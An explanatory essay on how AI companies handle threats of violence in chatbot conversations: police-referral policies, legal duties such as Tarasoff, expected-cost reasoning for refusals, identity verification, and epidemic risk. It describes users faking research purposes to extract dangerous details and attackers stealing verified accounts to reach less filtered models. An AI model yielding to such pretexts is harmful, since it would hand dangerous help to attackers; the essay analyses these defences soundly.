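OpenAI commits to notifying the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Google's policy on government requests allows the company to share information, but does not require it to, if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent death or serious physical harm. Its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. Anthropic's privacy policy likewise allows disclosures it considers necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. OpenAI has handled self-harm separately, by offering users safety resources, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. None of the three companies' rules specifies how likely violence must be before the company will act.

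American law doesn't clearly require chatbot companies to report planned violence, as AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) noted. It does require online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. A duty to report threats would be much harder to apply. Possessing an illegal image is already a crime, and software can match it against known images, but a violent message is only evidence of what somebody might do. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life, including one that is likely to happen. It is less clear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot.

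The American lawsuits could lead courts to create a duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. The patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police questioned and released him, and he later killed her. OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

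OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a therapist with fifty patients knows their names and histories and can interpret a threat far better than a company that picks one conversation out of hundreds of millions. However, OpenAI's voluntary rule is broader in one respect than the duty it denies having, since the rule can cover a user who never mentions a target. The main difference between the rule and the duty is that OpenAI can change the rule whenever it likes.

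A badly designed duty to report could still make matters worse. If victims could sue a company over every attacker it failed to report, and nobody could sue it over a false alarm, its lawyers would tell it to report all 5,040 flagged users. With no liability, a company could avoid trouble with its customers by reporting hardly anyone. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious threats, while Geist, a Canadian law professor, prefers transparency over more reporting to police. A law could do some of both by requiring companies to publish their standards and error rates, and by protecting those that follow their standards in good faith.

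### Users who declare a good purpose

Admissions of bad intent deserve more weight than claims of good intent, which are easy to fake. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to kill their classmates usually gains nothing by lying, while someone who asks for help with a dangerous pathogen may get an answer they would not otherwise get by saying it is for vaccine research. If a model answers such requests only when users give a reason, attackers will learn to give one.

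OpenAI deals with this partly by trying to give answers that are safe whatever the user's reason. ChatGPT may discuss violence for factual, historical or educational purposes, but should leave out detailed instructions that could help someone carry it out. In October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on details of past mass attacks, which apply whatever reason a user gives, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A historian of school shootings will therefore lose some useful detail along with everybody else. ChatGPT will also be more cautious when a user's recent conversations contain warning signs.

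Rules against giving dangerous details do little when each question looks ordinary. The man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT had given him factual answers that were widely available on the internet. In that case, any warning could only have come from the pattern of his questions or from other things he said.

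Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that is best overall. A user's context and stated reasons can affect the answer, but the model should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million means harm.

It could make sense for a model to refuse a request even when almost everyone who sends it is honest. In an invented example, a million people ask for the same detail about a pathogen, all of them give professional reasons, and one is an attacker. Answering saves each honest user $10 worth of time, or about $10 million in total. But if the answer raises the attacker's chance of causing a $1 trillion epidemic by 0.1 percentage points, its expected cost is $1 billion, so the model should refuse everyone. If the worst outcome were a $1,000 burglary, the model should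 answer even if half of the senders were burglars.

### Proof of identity and employment

Developers can help honest users by asking for proof instead of reasons. If a verification scheme let through all the honest users in the pathogen example but made it 1,000 times less likely that an attacker was among those verified, the expected cost of answering would fall from $1 billion to $1 million, and the model could then answer them. Passing verification is also evidence of honest intent because it is risky for an attacker, who has to use forged documents or attach a real name to the questions.

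OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives people who do defensive security work fuller access to the company's models. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. For biology, OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to give vetted institutions fuller access. A developer can learn more from proof that someone works at an institution than from an identity document, because an employer has usually checked a scientist's qualifications and can supervise the work.

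However, neither kind of proof establishes what a person wants. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a good professional reason to ask about anthrax, and his employer would have confirmed it. Verification would still have given investigators his name and a record of his questions. It also lets a developer compare users' questions with their stated work. A user who gained access for vaccine research but asks mainly about something else deserves further review.

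Such schemes work badly for people without a well-known employer, such as independent researchers and students at universities the developer has never heard of. They also give attackers a reason to steal accounts. A developer that checks a scientist's passport only once may give an unfiltered model to anyone who has the scientist's password.

### From shootings to epidemics

Plots to cause an epidemic are much rarer than shootings. Righetti's central estimate for the general population, about one person in 100 million each year, would imply five such people among 500 million users. A system as accurate as the one in the earlier example would flag four of them and 5,000 harmless users, so only about one flagged user in 1,250 would be a real plotter.

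The higher stakes of an epidemic could justify acting on weaker evidence. If every shooter in the earlier example would kill eight people, each flag represents about 0.06 expected deaths. If each person plotting an epidemic had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, each flag would represent 0.8 expected deaths, more than twelve times as many. But a company can't assume that its system would detect plotters as well as it detects shooters. It can test the system on past shooters' conversations, but nobody has a collection of conversations from people who went on to cause epidemics. The company would therefore have little idea whether it was detecting 80% of plotters or 8%, especially since a careful plotter's questions may read like coursework.

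Refusing to answer is also more useful against an epidemic than against a shooting. Someone who already has a gun needs little from a chatbot, so the conversation is mainly useful as a warning. Making a pathogen may require a great deal of help, which a company can withhold without deciding who means harm. Strict limits on the most dangerous biological information, with verified access for scientists who need it, should therefore do more than police referrals to prevent a biological attack.

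Referrals to the police would still matter for users who reveal a plot, but OpenAI's requirement that the risk be imminent fits these cases badly. Making a biological weapon could take many months. A user who described a serious plan to release one next year might not meet the requirement, even though the police would have the best chance of stopping the plan if they heard about it now.
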